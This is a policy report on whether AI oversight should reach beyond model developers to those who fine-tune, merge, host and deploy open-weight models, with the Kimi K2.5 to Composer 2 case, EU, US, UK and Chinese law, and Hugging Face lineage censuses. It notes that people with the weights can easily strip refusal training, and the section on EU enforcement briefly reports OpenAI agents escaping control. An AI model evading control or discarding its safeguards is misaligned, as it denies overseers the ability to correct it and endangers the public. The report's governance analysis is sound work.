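# AI oversight focused on developers, and the many who modify, host and deploy their models

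## The actors who modify, host and deploy AI models, and the objection to overseeing developers alone

Developer-focused oversight of artificial intelligence places legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and few or none on the people and firms who later modify those models, run them on their own machines or build products on them. Several governments, including the European Union, mainly take this approach. Critics object that it misses most of the people involved, especially when a company has published its model for anyone to download. The strength of this objection depends on what happens to a model between its developer and its eventual user, and on who controls it at each point.

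### From training to release

An upstream developer is an organisation that trains a general-purpose model from scratch. Training is a long series of small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of the most advanced systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The result is a very large file of weights, and anyone who has it can run, copy and change the model without the developer's help.

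Once training ends, the developer chooses how to release the model. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet to its servers or a partner's. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar phrase "open source" for such releases because the developer often keeps the training data and code private. Without these, people who download the weights can alter the model freely but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

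Modifiers, hosts and deployers come further along the chain. Modifiers change a model that someone else trained. Hosts run a model on owned or rented machines so that they or others can use it. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work or product, whether or not they changed the model. One firm often has several of these roles. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call modifiers "downstream developers" and define the category broadly enough to include people who only attach tools to a model as well as people who retrain it. Closed models have modifiers too, since some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of data) without giving them the weights.

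### One model's route: Kimi K2.5

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry records that the company published the weights on Hugging Face under a modified version of the MIT licence (a short, permissive software licence), but did not publish the training code.

The file takes up 600 gigabytes, which is too much for most machines, so other people compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which loses some accuracy. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* guide offers a 240-gigabyte version, which still needs an expensive workstation. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide describes a later compression of the larger Kimi K3 from 1.56 terabytes to 594 gigabytes. Another group, mlx-community, converted K2.5 to a different file format and reposted it. Its *Kimi-K2.5* page showed 168,824 downloads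 in a month, though one person or automated script can account for many downloads. Repackaging and reposting a model is called redistribution, and it gives people more places to get the model without adding to what the model can do.

Most users go to a host instead of downloading a model. The chip maker NVIDIA did not develop Kimi K2.5 but offers it through its own trial service. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* page puts users under NVIDIA's terms of service and model licence, and lists Moonshot's licence as additional information. Another host, Fireworks AI, which rents out computers for running and training models, served the modifier whose work on Kimi K2.5 is best documented.

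That modifier is Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor compared several base models, chose Kimi K2.5 and trained it in two stages. The first stage continued the model's original kind of training on a large body of text, mostly computer code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model made several attempts at each programming task, software scored the attempts, and the training adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely. Cursor also gave the model tools to read and edit files, run commands on a computer and search the web. The result, Composer 2, is a derivative model, meaning one made from another model.

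The changes were large. On Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, a little above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and a little below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%). That benchmark favors Composer 2, which was trained for the same kind of work. But Composer 2 also gained on two public benchmarks, from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the improvement is real even if its size depends on who measures it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists evaluations of how the model handles vague requests, instructions, questions that call for no editing, code quality and interruptions. None of those five tests whether the model would help an attacker, though Cursor may have run such tests elsewhere.

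Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, the company confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi in the product and pressed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. Cursor had an obvious interest in a low figure for Moonshot's share. If the figure is right, though, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, which does not fit the usual picture of a modifier as someone making light adjustments to another company's work. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

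Deployment is the last step. Cursor sells Composer 2.5, a successor built on the same open weights, to individuals, teams and companies, with subscriptions from $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A bank whose programmers use it would be a deployer, three companies away from Moonshot counting Fireworks. Other deployers have fewer companies between them and Moonshot. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its "lower-level work" to a later version, Kimi K2.6. The same article reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its own model, Inkling, which fits none of the roles well. Training data can pass on some of what a model does without any of its weights, so a record of which model descends from which would probably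 not show the connection.

Merging is better documented in another family of models. The German consultancy TNG combined two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by blending their weights, without further training. TNG (2025) reported that this took less than an hour of ordinary processor time for a model of 671 billion weights. The hosting service Chutes was soon running the merged model at over three billion tokens (word fragments) a day, close to a billion of which came through another intermediary, OpenRouter. A few days after reporting this, TNG (2025) published a successor, merged from three DeepSeek models, under the MIT licence. These merges took far less money and skill than DeepSeek had put into the original models.

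### What a developer can still see and stop

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and how long they last depends on whether they are in the model's weights or on the server that runs it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, changes the weights, so every copy of the model contains it. The other safeguards require control of the server: screening requests and answers with software, monitoring for suspicious patterns, banning particular users, fixing the defences when someone gets around them, and withdrawing the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction and adds that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

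The two layers can be separated in practice. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well recent models could attack computer systems. To measure the full ability of the closed American models, the testers ran them without the server-side safeguards that the public versions keep. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed less preparation, because its own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write working attacks on software. Moonshot published the model's weights within days of the assessment. Better refusal training would help only up to a point. CAISI judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

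What remains in the developer's hands therefore varies with the form of release and with whose machines run the model.

| How the model reaches users | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, on the developer's own servers | Requests and answers, by account | A single request, an account or the whole service |
| Closed, on a partner's servers | Depends on the agreement; the partner handles the traffic | Depends on the agreement; the weights stay out of public hands |
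| Open-weight, on another company's servers | Nothing directly; the host is in a position to monitor | Only what a licence or contract lets it enforce |
| Open-weight, on a private machine | Nothing | In practice, nothing |

Licences constrain those who use a model less than one might hope. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone copy, merge, fine-tune, deploy or sell the model, and its only condition that touches on safety is that users obey the law. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could in principle write safety terms into such agreements, but the published text uses the threshold for commercial purposes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the one addition that the earlier Kimi K2 licence made to the standard MIT text,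 which required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

An open-weight developer has nearly all its control before release, when it can test the model, train it to refuse harmful requests, or decide not to publish it. Afterwards it can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old one. AISI points out that users value this permanence because an organisation can run the model privately, send no data to anyone and rely on a system that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

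### The case for starting with developers, and the objection to stopping there

Developer-focused oversight has practical advantages. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms in the United States building AI at the frontier, few enough that a small agency could get to know each one. These firms have money and technical staff, and they can test a model before anyone else uses it. Williams and colleagues, who worry about modifiers more than most, still call them a sensible place to begin. A duty on the developer also spares thousands of smaller businesses the cost of compliance. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to determine which firms or models they cover. Supporters of this approach don't think it covers everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already crimes whoever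 commits them.

The objection is that overseeing developers alone leaves out the many others who modify, host and deploy their models. It rests on five claims, each of which could be false or only partly true.

1. Current law asks little of modifiers, hosts and deployers. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few modifiers to fall under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though data-protection and product-security law may reach them.
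2. These actors are numerous. Williams and colleagues put modifiers in the thousands as of early 2025, and they form a long tail of individuals, academics and start-ups behind a few large companies.
3. They can raise risk, either by removing safeguards or by making a model more capable, and they can do it by accident as well as on purpose.
4. Some of them do so, and people come to harm. Here Williams and colleagues concede that verified cases are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that a modification is hard to prove as the cause, and that journalists report the misuse and seldom ask which model lay behind it.
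5. Measures taken at the developer do not survive release.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. The claim that developers' measures fail to survive release is close to plain fact for the server-side safeguards of an open-weight model. It is mostly wrong for a closed model, because the developer goes on screening requests for as long as it offers the service, although a customer who fine-tunes the model can still weaken its refusals. Large numbers matter only in combination with risk. A hundred thousand compressed copies of a harmless model are not a problem, but a single copy of a dangerous one may be. A modifier's ability to raise risk also does not show that the modifier has done so. Composer 2 is much better at programming than Kimi K2.5, and nothing in its history suggests that Cursor's customers have done harm with it.

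The objection also assumes, though critics do not always say so, that duties placed further down the chain would achieve something. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a modifier may not know enough about the underlying model to recognise a new risk, let alone fix it, and that compliance costs fall hardest on the smallest firms. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to register the change with a regulator. If nobody downstream can usefully bear a duty, the gap in developer-focused oversight is real, but new duties on modifiers and hosts would not close it.

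Aviation has long spread such duties along its whole chain. The manufacturer needs a certificate for each type of aircraft, and anyone else who wants to alter an approved design must first obtain a supplemental certificate, which Williams and colleagues offer as a possible model for AI. Regulators also certify the airlines that fly the aircraft and the stations that repair them.

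## What current laws require of modifiers, hosts and deployers

A company that screens job applicants with AI in the European Union is regulated, but someone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model and posts the result for free is close to unregulated, at least under laws written specifically for AI. Critics of developer-focused oversight sometimes overlook this difference and call everyone after the developer "unregulated".

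### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts CVs. The model rules apply to the "provider", who develops a model or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

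The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

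The Act does not specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission uses them to enforce the Act's rules on models.

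When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) if it does not. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP, which is where the lower threshold comes from.

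A worked example shows how high the line is. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (1.5×10¹³) = 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1×10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred novels, takes 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2×10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 50,000 times below the line. P is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and the test comes down to the amount of training data. This modifier would need five trillion tokens to become a provider. The fallback value is stricter, but the fine-tuning would still fall short of it by a factor of almost 800.

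The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Cursor may be one of the exceptions. According to its vice-president's figure, Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 using about three times the original model's compute, which is nine times what the test for becoming a provider requires.

### What the compute test misses

Compute measures how much training someone did, but the concern about modifiers is mostly what the training was for. Training on a small dataset of harmful requests and answers that comply with them takes no more compute than training on a small dataset of recipes. Modifiers can also change what a model does without training it, by connecting it to tools or rewriting its instructions, and these changes add no training compute.

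Under the guidelines, a provider who estimates the total compute behind a merged model has to include the compute used to train the models that went into it. It would be odd to apply that rule to the one-third test as well, because the same paragraph covers any model that starts from existing weights. The original developer's compute would then count toward every fine-tuner's total, and every fine-tuner would become a provider. But if only the modifier's own compute counts, TNG's merges of DeepSeek models fall far below the threshold. Similarly, in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, the compute used to train the "parent" model does not count. The test also applies to each modification separately, so ten people could each add a tenth of the original compute in succession, doubling the total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

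The European Commission uses a compute test partly because modifiers can work out their compute fairly easily, whereas a test of dangerousness would require thousands of small firms to evaluate their models just to learn whether the law covered them. The Commission also calls the criterion forward-looking, since modifiers may come to use more compute. It argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. EU law therefore leaves the risk from light fine-tuning of the most powerful models with the original provider, who must consider it when assessing the original model. The Act requires no such assessment from anyone for a model below the systemic-risk level, such as the one in the worked example.

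A stricter reading is possible. The one-third threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying principle concerns significant changes in capabilities or systemic risk, which even a tiny amount of training might cause. The Commission could try to argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has become its provider, though nothing in the FAQ suggests that it plans to.

The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold depend on the model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only the modification and the data used for it. For a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. In both cases, a modifier outside the EU has to appoint a representative within it, unless an exemption applies.

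### Hosts and open-weight releases

The rules for models largely leave out hosts. If a developer uploads a model to a third-party repository such as Hugging Face, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider, so the repository does not take on a developer's duties by storing the file. A company that runs an unmodified open-weight model for paying customers seems to be in the same position, because it neither developed the model nor was the first to supply it. If the company builds its own chatbot on the model, it may become the provider of an AI system and take on the duties of that role.

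A company can come under the model rules without using any compute to change a model. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others can distribute or use its model, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's servers, it can be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and regards control over the weights as an important factor. The developer controls the weights in this arrangement, so it is more likely to count as the modifier.

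The Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some duties. A provider that qualifies does not have to write the technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and it loses the exemptions if the model has systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemptions, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. A licence does not qualify if it adds conditions based on the scale of use or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because it requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The Commission does allow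 proportionate safety restrictions, so a developer can forbid dangerous uses without losing the exemptions.

The Act has a broader exemption for AI systems. Most of its rules do not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence, but the rules on high-risk systems, banned practices and transparency still apply.

### What deployers owe

The AI Act has imposed duties on deployers from the start. These duties depend on what the deployer uses AI for, not on how powerful the model is or whether anyone has modified it. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

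Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to disclose certain uses of AI to the people affected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop that must now put up a notice because its cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements. Deployers must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Companies that supplied content-generating systems before August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output, but deployers had no grace period.

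The AI Act imposes heavier duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit among these uses. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the systems, keep their logs, and stop using them and report it if they appear dangerous. Public bodies, and banks that score people's creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

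These duties were due to start in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also softened a duty that had applied to nearly every business using AI. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

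A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies such a system or uses an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a general chatbot. No compute threshold applies. Under the Omnibus, the company that first supplied the system must now give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing, and it can now be fined for refusing. These duties don't apply if the company clearly specified that its system should not be turned to high-risk uses.

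A related rule is poorly suited to open-weight models. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide. The rule exempts people who publish free and open-source components, unless those components are general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require an open-weight developer to have a written agreement with every company that downloaded its model for a high-risk product.

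These rules usefully protect job applicants, borrowers and patients, but they barely address attackers who use capable models. A bank whose programmers use Composer 2 would have to give its staff some AI training but would have few other obligations.

### The ban on systems that make sexual abuse images

One EU rule applies to small modifiers, however little compute they use. The Omnibus added a ninth practice to the AI Act's list of banned practices, effective 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council set different conditions for suppliers and users.

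A supplier breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. The regulation's preamble mentions cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material on purpose.

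The phrase about significant technical modification divides responsibility between the original developer and those further along the chain. If an open-weight image model produces abusive images only after someone has fine-tuned it heavily, the original developer is probably not responsible, but the person who fine-tuned it and sells the result as a "nudify" service is. When people get around a published model's safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The preamble names open-source releases in particular, so a developer who cannot patch the copies already in circulation presumably has to do less.

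Some people still fall outside the ban, so criminal law has to deal with them. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights with no interface may not be one. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market. Someone who makes the images at home for private reasons is not a deployer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to fix or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

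Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the recipients as leading developers and says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says dozens of companies received them. Only a handful of firms are at the frontier, so the recipients presumably included some smaller providers.

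A European Commission spokesman warned on 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped control, that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall order goes to the provider, so it would achieve little against an open-weight model already in circulation.

Most deployers answer to national authorities rather than the AI Office. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of a system only when the same company or group of companies made both the system and the model inside it, with some exceptions, or when the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National supervision is behind schedule. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would act as their single point of contact, 高 reports, although the deadline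 was August 2025. For now, the EU has a working enforcer for developers' duties but largely lacks one for deployers' duties.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers" of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

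Fine-tuning a covered model does not by itself make someone a covered developer. The statute counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on the model. On the most natural reading, a modifier must use that much compute itself to be covered. The fine-tuning in the worked example uses less than one two-millionth of the threshold. Training the 70-billion-weight base model takes about one-sixteenth, so its developer would not be covered either.

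California had considered a lower threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would still have covered only very large modifiers, those who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows fifteen days. As in California, the main duties fall on companies that train frontier models, so an ordinary fine-tuner, host or deployer has no duties under either law.

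Federal action focuses on the same few companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

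The order to Anthropic worked because the company still held the weights. If the weights had been released openly, the order would have had as little effect as an EU recall. American export rules also generally exclude technology that its owner has already published. Testing before release could in principle cover both open-weight and closed models, but a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Moonshot or DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the framework treats open weights. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

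### Britain and China

Britain, like China, offers an alternative to a compute threshold. Its Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Adapting" covers fine-tuning, and possession is enough, so the offence applies to hobbyists and private users whom the EU's ban may miss. However, it covers only one kind of harm, and police have to find offenders before they can enforce it.

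China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. They define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service, including by giving other software access to a model. Providers are responsible for the content their service generates. They must stop illegal output, correct the model that produced it, and label synthetic images and video. If the service could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities.

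A small firm that runs a public chatbot on another developer's open weights therefore has the same basic duties as a large developer with its own chatbot. The Chinese measures cover public-facing hosts and deployers more directly than any law in Europe or America. But much of what they require serves political censorship, and they exempt research and internal use. They also do little about Chinese weights that people abroad download and run, since posting a file for foreign users does not appear to count as a service to the Chinese public.

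### General law

Laws not specifically about AI fill some of the gaps. European data-protection law applies to hosts and deployers that handle personal data, whoever trained the model. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable for defects as if it had made the product itself. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover unpaid modifiers either. Existing criminal law also applies, and US federal law now makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

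Most of this general law applies after something has gone wrong. It can punish a person or compensate a victim, but it rarely requires anyone to test a modified model before posting it.

| Actor | EU AI Act | California and New York frontier laws | China's service rules | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that lightly fine-tunes a model | No model duties; system duties if it sells a product; image ban | None | Apply if it serves the public | Product liability, data protection |
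| Company that uses over a third of the original compute | Provider duties, generally limited to its changes; full duties if the original has systemic risk | None unless it uses 10²⁶ FLOP itself | Apply if it serves the public | Product liability, data protection |
| Hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model for free | Probably none | None | None for posting a file alone | Criminal law, including the British offence |
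| Model hub | Not the provider of models that others upload | None | Apply only if it also runs models for the public | Rules on illegal online content |
| Host of an unmodified open-weight model | Probably no model duties; system duties if it adds its own product | None | Apply if it serves the public | Data protection |
| Business or public body that deploys AI | Staff training and disclosure now; high-risk duties from December 2027; banned practices | None | Apply if it serves the public; internal use exempt | Data protection, discrimination law |
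| Private person running a model at home | None | None | None | Criminal law |

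## Counts of derivative models and the people who make them

Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers in the thousands, but nobody keeps a register of them. Researchers have to work from what people publish, mainly on Hugging Face, which holds millions of public models. Counting models is a poor substitute for counting modifiers, because one person can upload hundreds of models and many uploads are copies of existing ones.

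### How researchers trace a model's parents

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with its own public page. The uploader can attach labels, called metadata, that give the model's licence, its language and the "base model" it was made from. The base-model label also records the kind of change: fine-tuning, merging, compression, or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model. A program can collect these labels for every public model and link each derivative to its declared base model. The links form family trees, each with an original model at its root.

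This method relies on uploaders to declare a model's parent model, and to do so honestly. A looser method counts every model tagged with a family's name. In March Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Some of the extra models are presumably true derivatives whose makers left the base-model label blank, while others may only mention Qwen.

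People can also research each model's parents by hand, which works for a few thousand models but not for millions. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the full history of weekly downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They paid trained annotators to find out how the most popular models were related, because Hugging Face's own labels often didn't show this. An expert checked about a tenth of the annotators' labels and found every category at least 90% accurate.

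Comparing weights can also help identify related models. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so a close match suggests that one model came from the other, or that both came from a third. The match alone doesn't show which came first. Long retraining, such as Cursor's of Kimi K2.5, weakens the resemblance, and the weights of a model trained only on another's answers may not resemble the other's at all. Researchers can also use statistics to guess a model's missing labels from its connections to labeled models.

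None of these methods finds models that their makers kept private. A census of public repositories would therefore miss Composer 2 but count the compressed copies of Kimi K2.5. Censuses of Hugging Face also leave out other hubs and any models deleted before the researchers collected their data. Mirrors, duplicate uploads and conversions to other file formats inflate the total, while false labels can raise or lower it.

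### The census of 1.86 million models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest published study of these family trees. It covers the metadata of all 1.86 million public models then on Hugging Face, as well as the text of the model cards, or documentation pages, that about two-thirds of them had.

The census contains 191,072 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its declared parent, or about one for every ten of the 1.86 million models on the hub. The other models are adapters, compressed copies or merges, or have no declared parent. The total number of models is therefore not a count of modifications, and the count of pairs is incomplete because many uploaders don't declare a parent.

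In most of the large families, one popular model has many direct children, and there are few later generations. About 41,000 of the fine-tuned models, a little over a fifth, have a parent that is itself a fine-tuned model. The rest derive directly from the original model in their family. But a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, with 147 models, is more typical. IBM's original has eighteen children, of which thirteen are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the family reaches a fifth generation through them.

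How many times a model has been modified matters for oversight because the developer tested the original. A model modified once may still behave much as the developer reported, although even light fine-tuning can weaken its refusals. After ten or twenty modifications by different people, the original test results are much weaker evidence of how the model behaves.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found a change in 15% of them. The changes are mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" ones, which generally require derivatives to stay open. Google, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative of Gemma to include its terms, which restrict uses such as sexually explicit content. But when a child of a Gemma model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither has restrictions of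 this kind.

A new licence label does not necessarily free anyone from the original terms, and some of these changes may well breach them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, if people choose a familiar licence from a menu without checking what the parent required. Someone who downloads the child model sees no sign of the original developer's restrictions. Most child models do keep the parent's licence, so the drift only partly weakens developers' terms.

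Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated. A short card is not in itself a sign of bad practice, because a compressed copy needs little explanation, and even under the EU's rules the modifier of an ordinary model has to document only the change. But an authority using public pages to learn what a modifier had done, and whether anyone had tested the result, would often find very little.

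The census has some built-in distortions. Developers often publish each size of a model as a separate original, so the census splits the Qwen1.5 models into several families even though they share a maker and a design. Changes to Hugging Face's upload forms also alter what people report, which can look like a change in the models. Laufer and colleagues measure how similar related models are by comparing their labels and model cards, not their behaviour. They find that two models derived from the same parent resemble each other in metadata more than either resembles the parent. This is better evidence of how people fill in forms than of whether their models share a dangerous ability.

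### How fast the numbers grew in 2026

The hub has grown by more than half since the census. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), citing the company's autumn edition, reports that the number had passed three million by the end of November.

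Qwen is now the most common starting point for derivative models. Constellation Research quotes the summer report as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, and as estimating that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. That would make Qwen derivatives 7% or 8% of everything new on the hub. At that rate, the total would have passed 170,000 in early November, which fits the autumn report's figure of more than 170,000.

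Alibaba's figure is about twice as high. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) quotes an August company statement that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Alibaba may have counted other hubs or used a looser definition, and it has an interest in reporting a large number. The hub's count of declared derivatives is better for most purposes because outsiders can check it against the labels. Agreement between reports is only limited confirmation, because they may use the same data. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, also takes its download counts and list of base models from Hugging Face, so it would repeat most errors in the labels.

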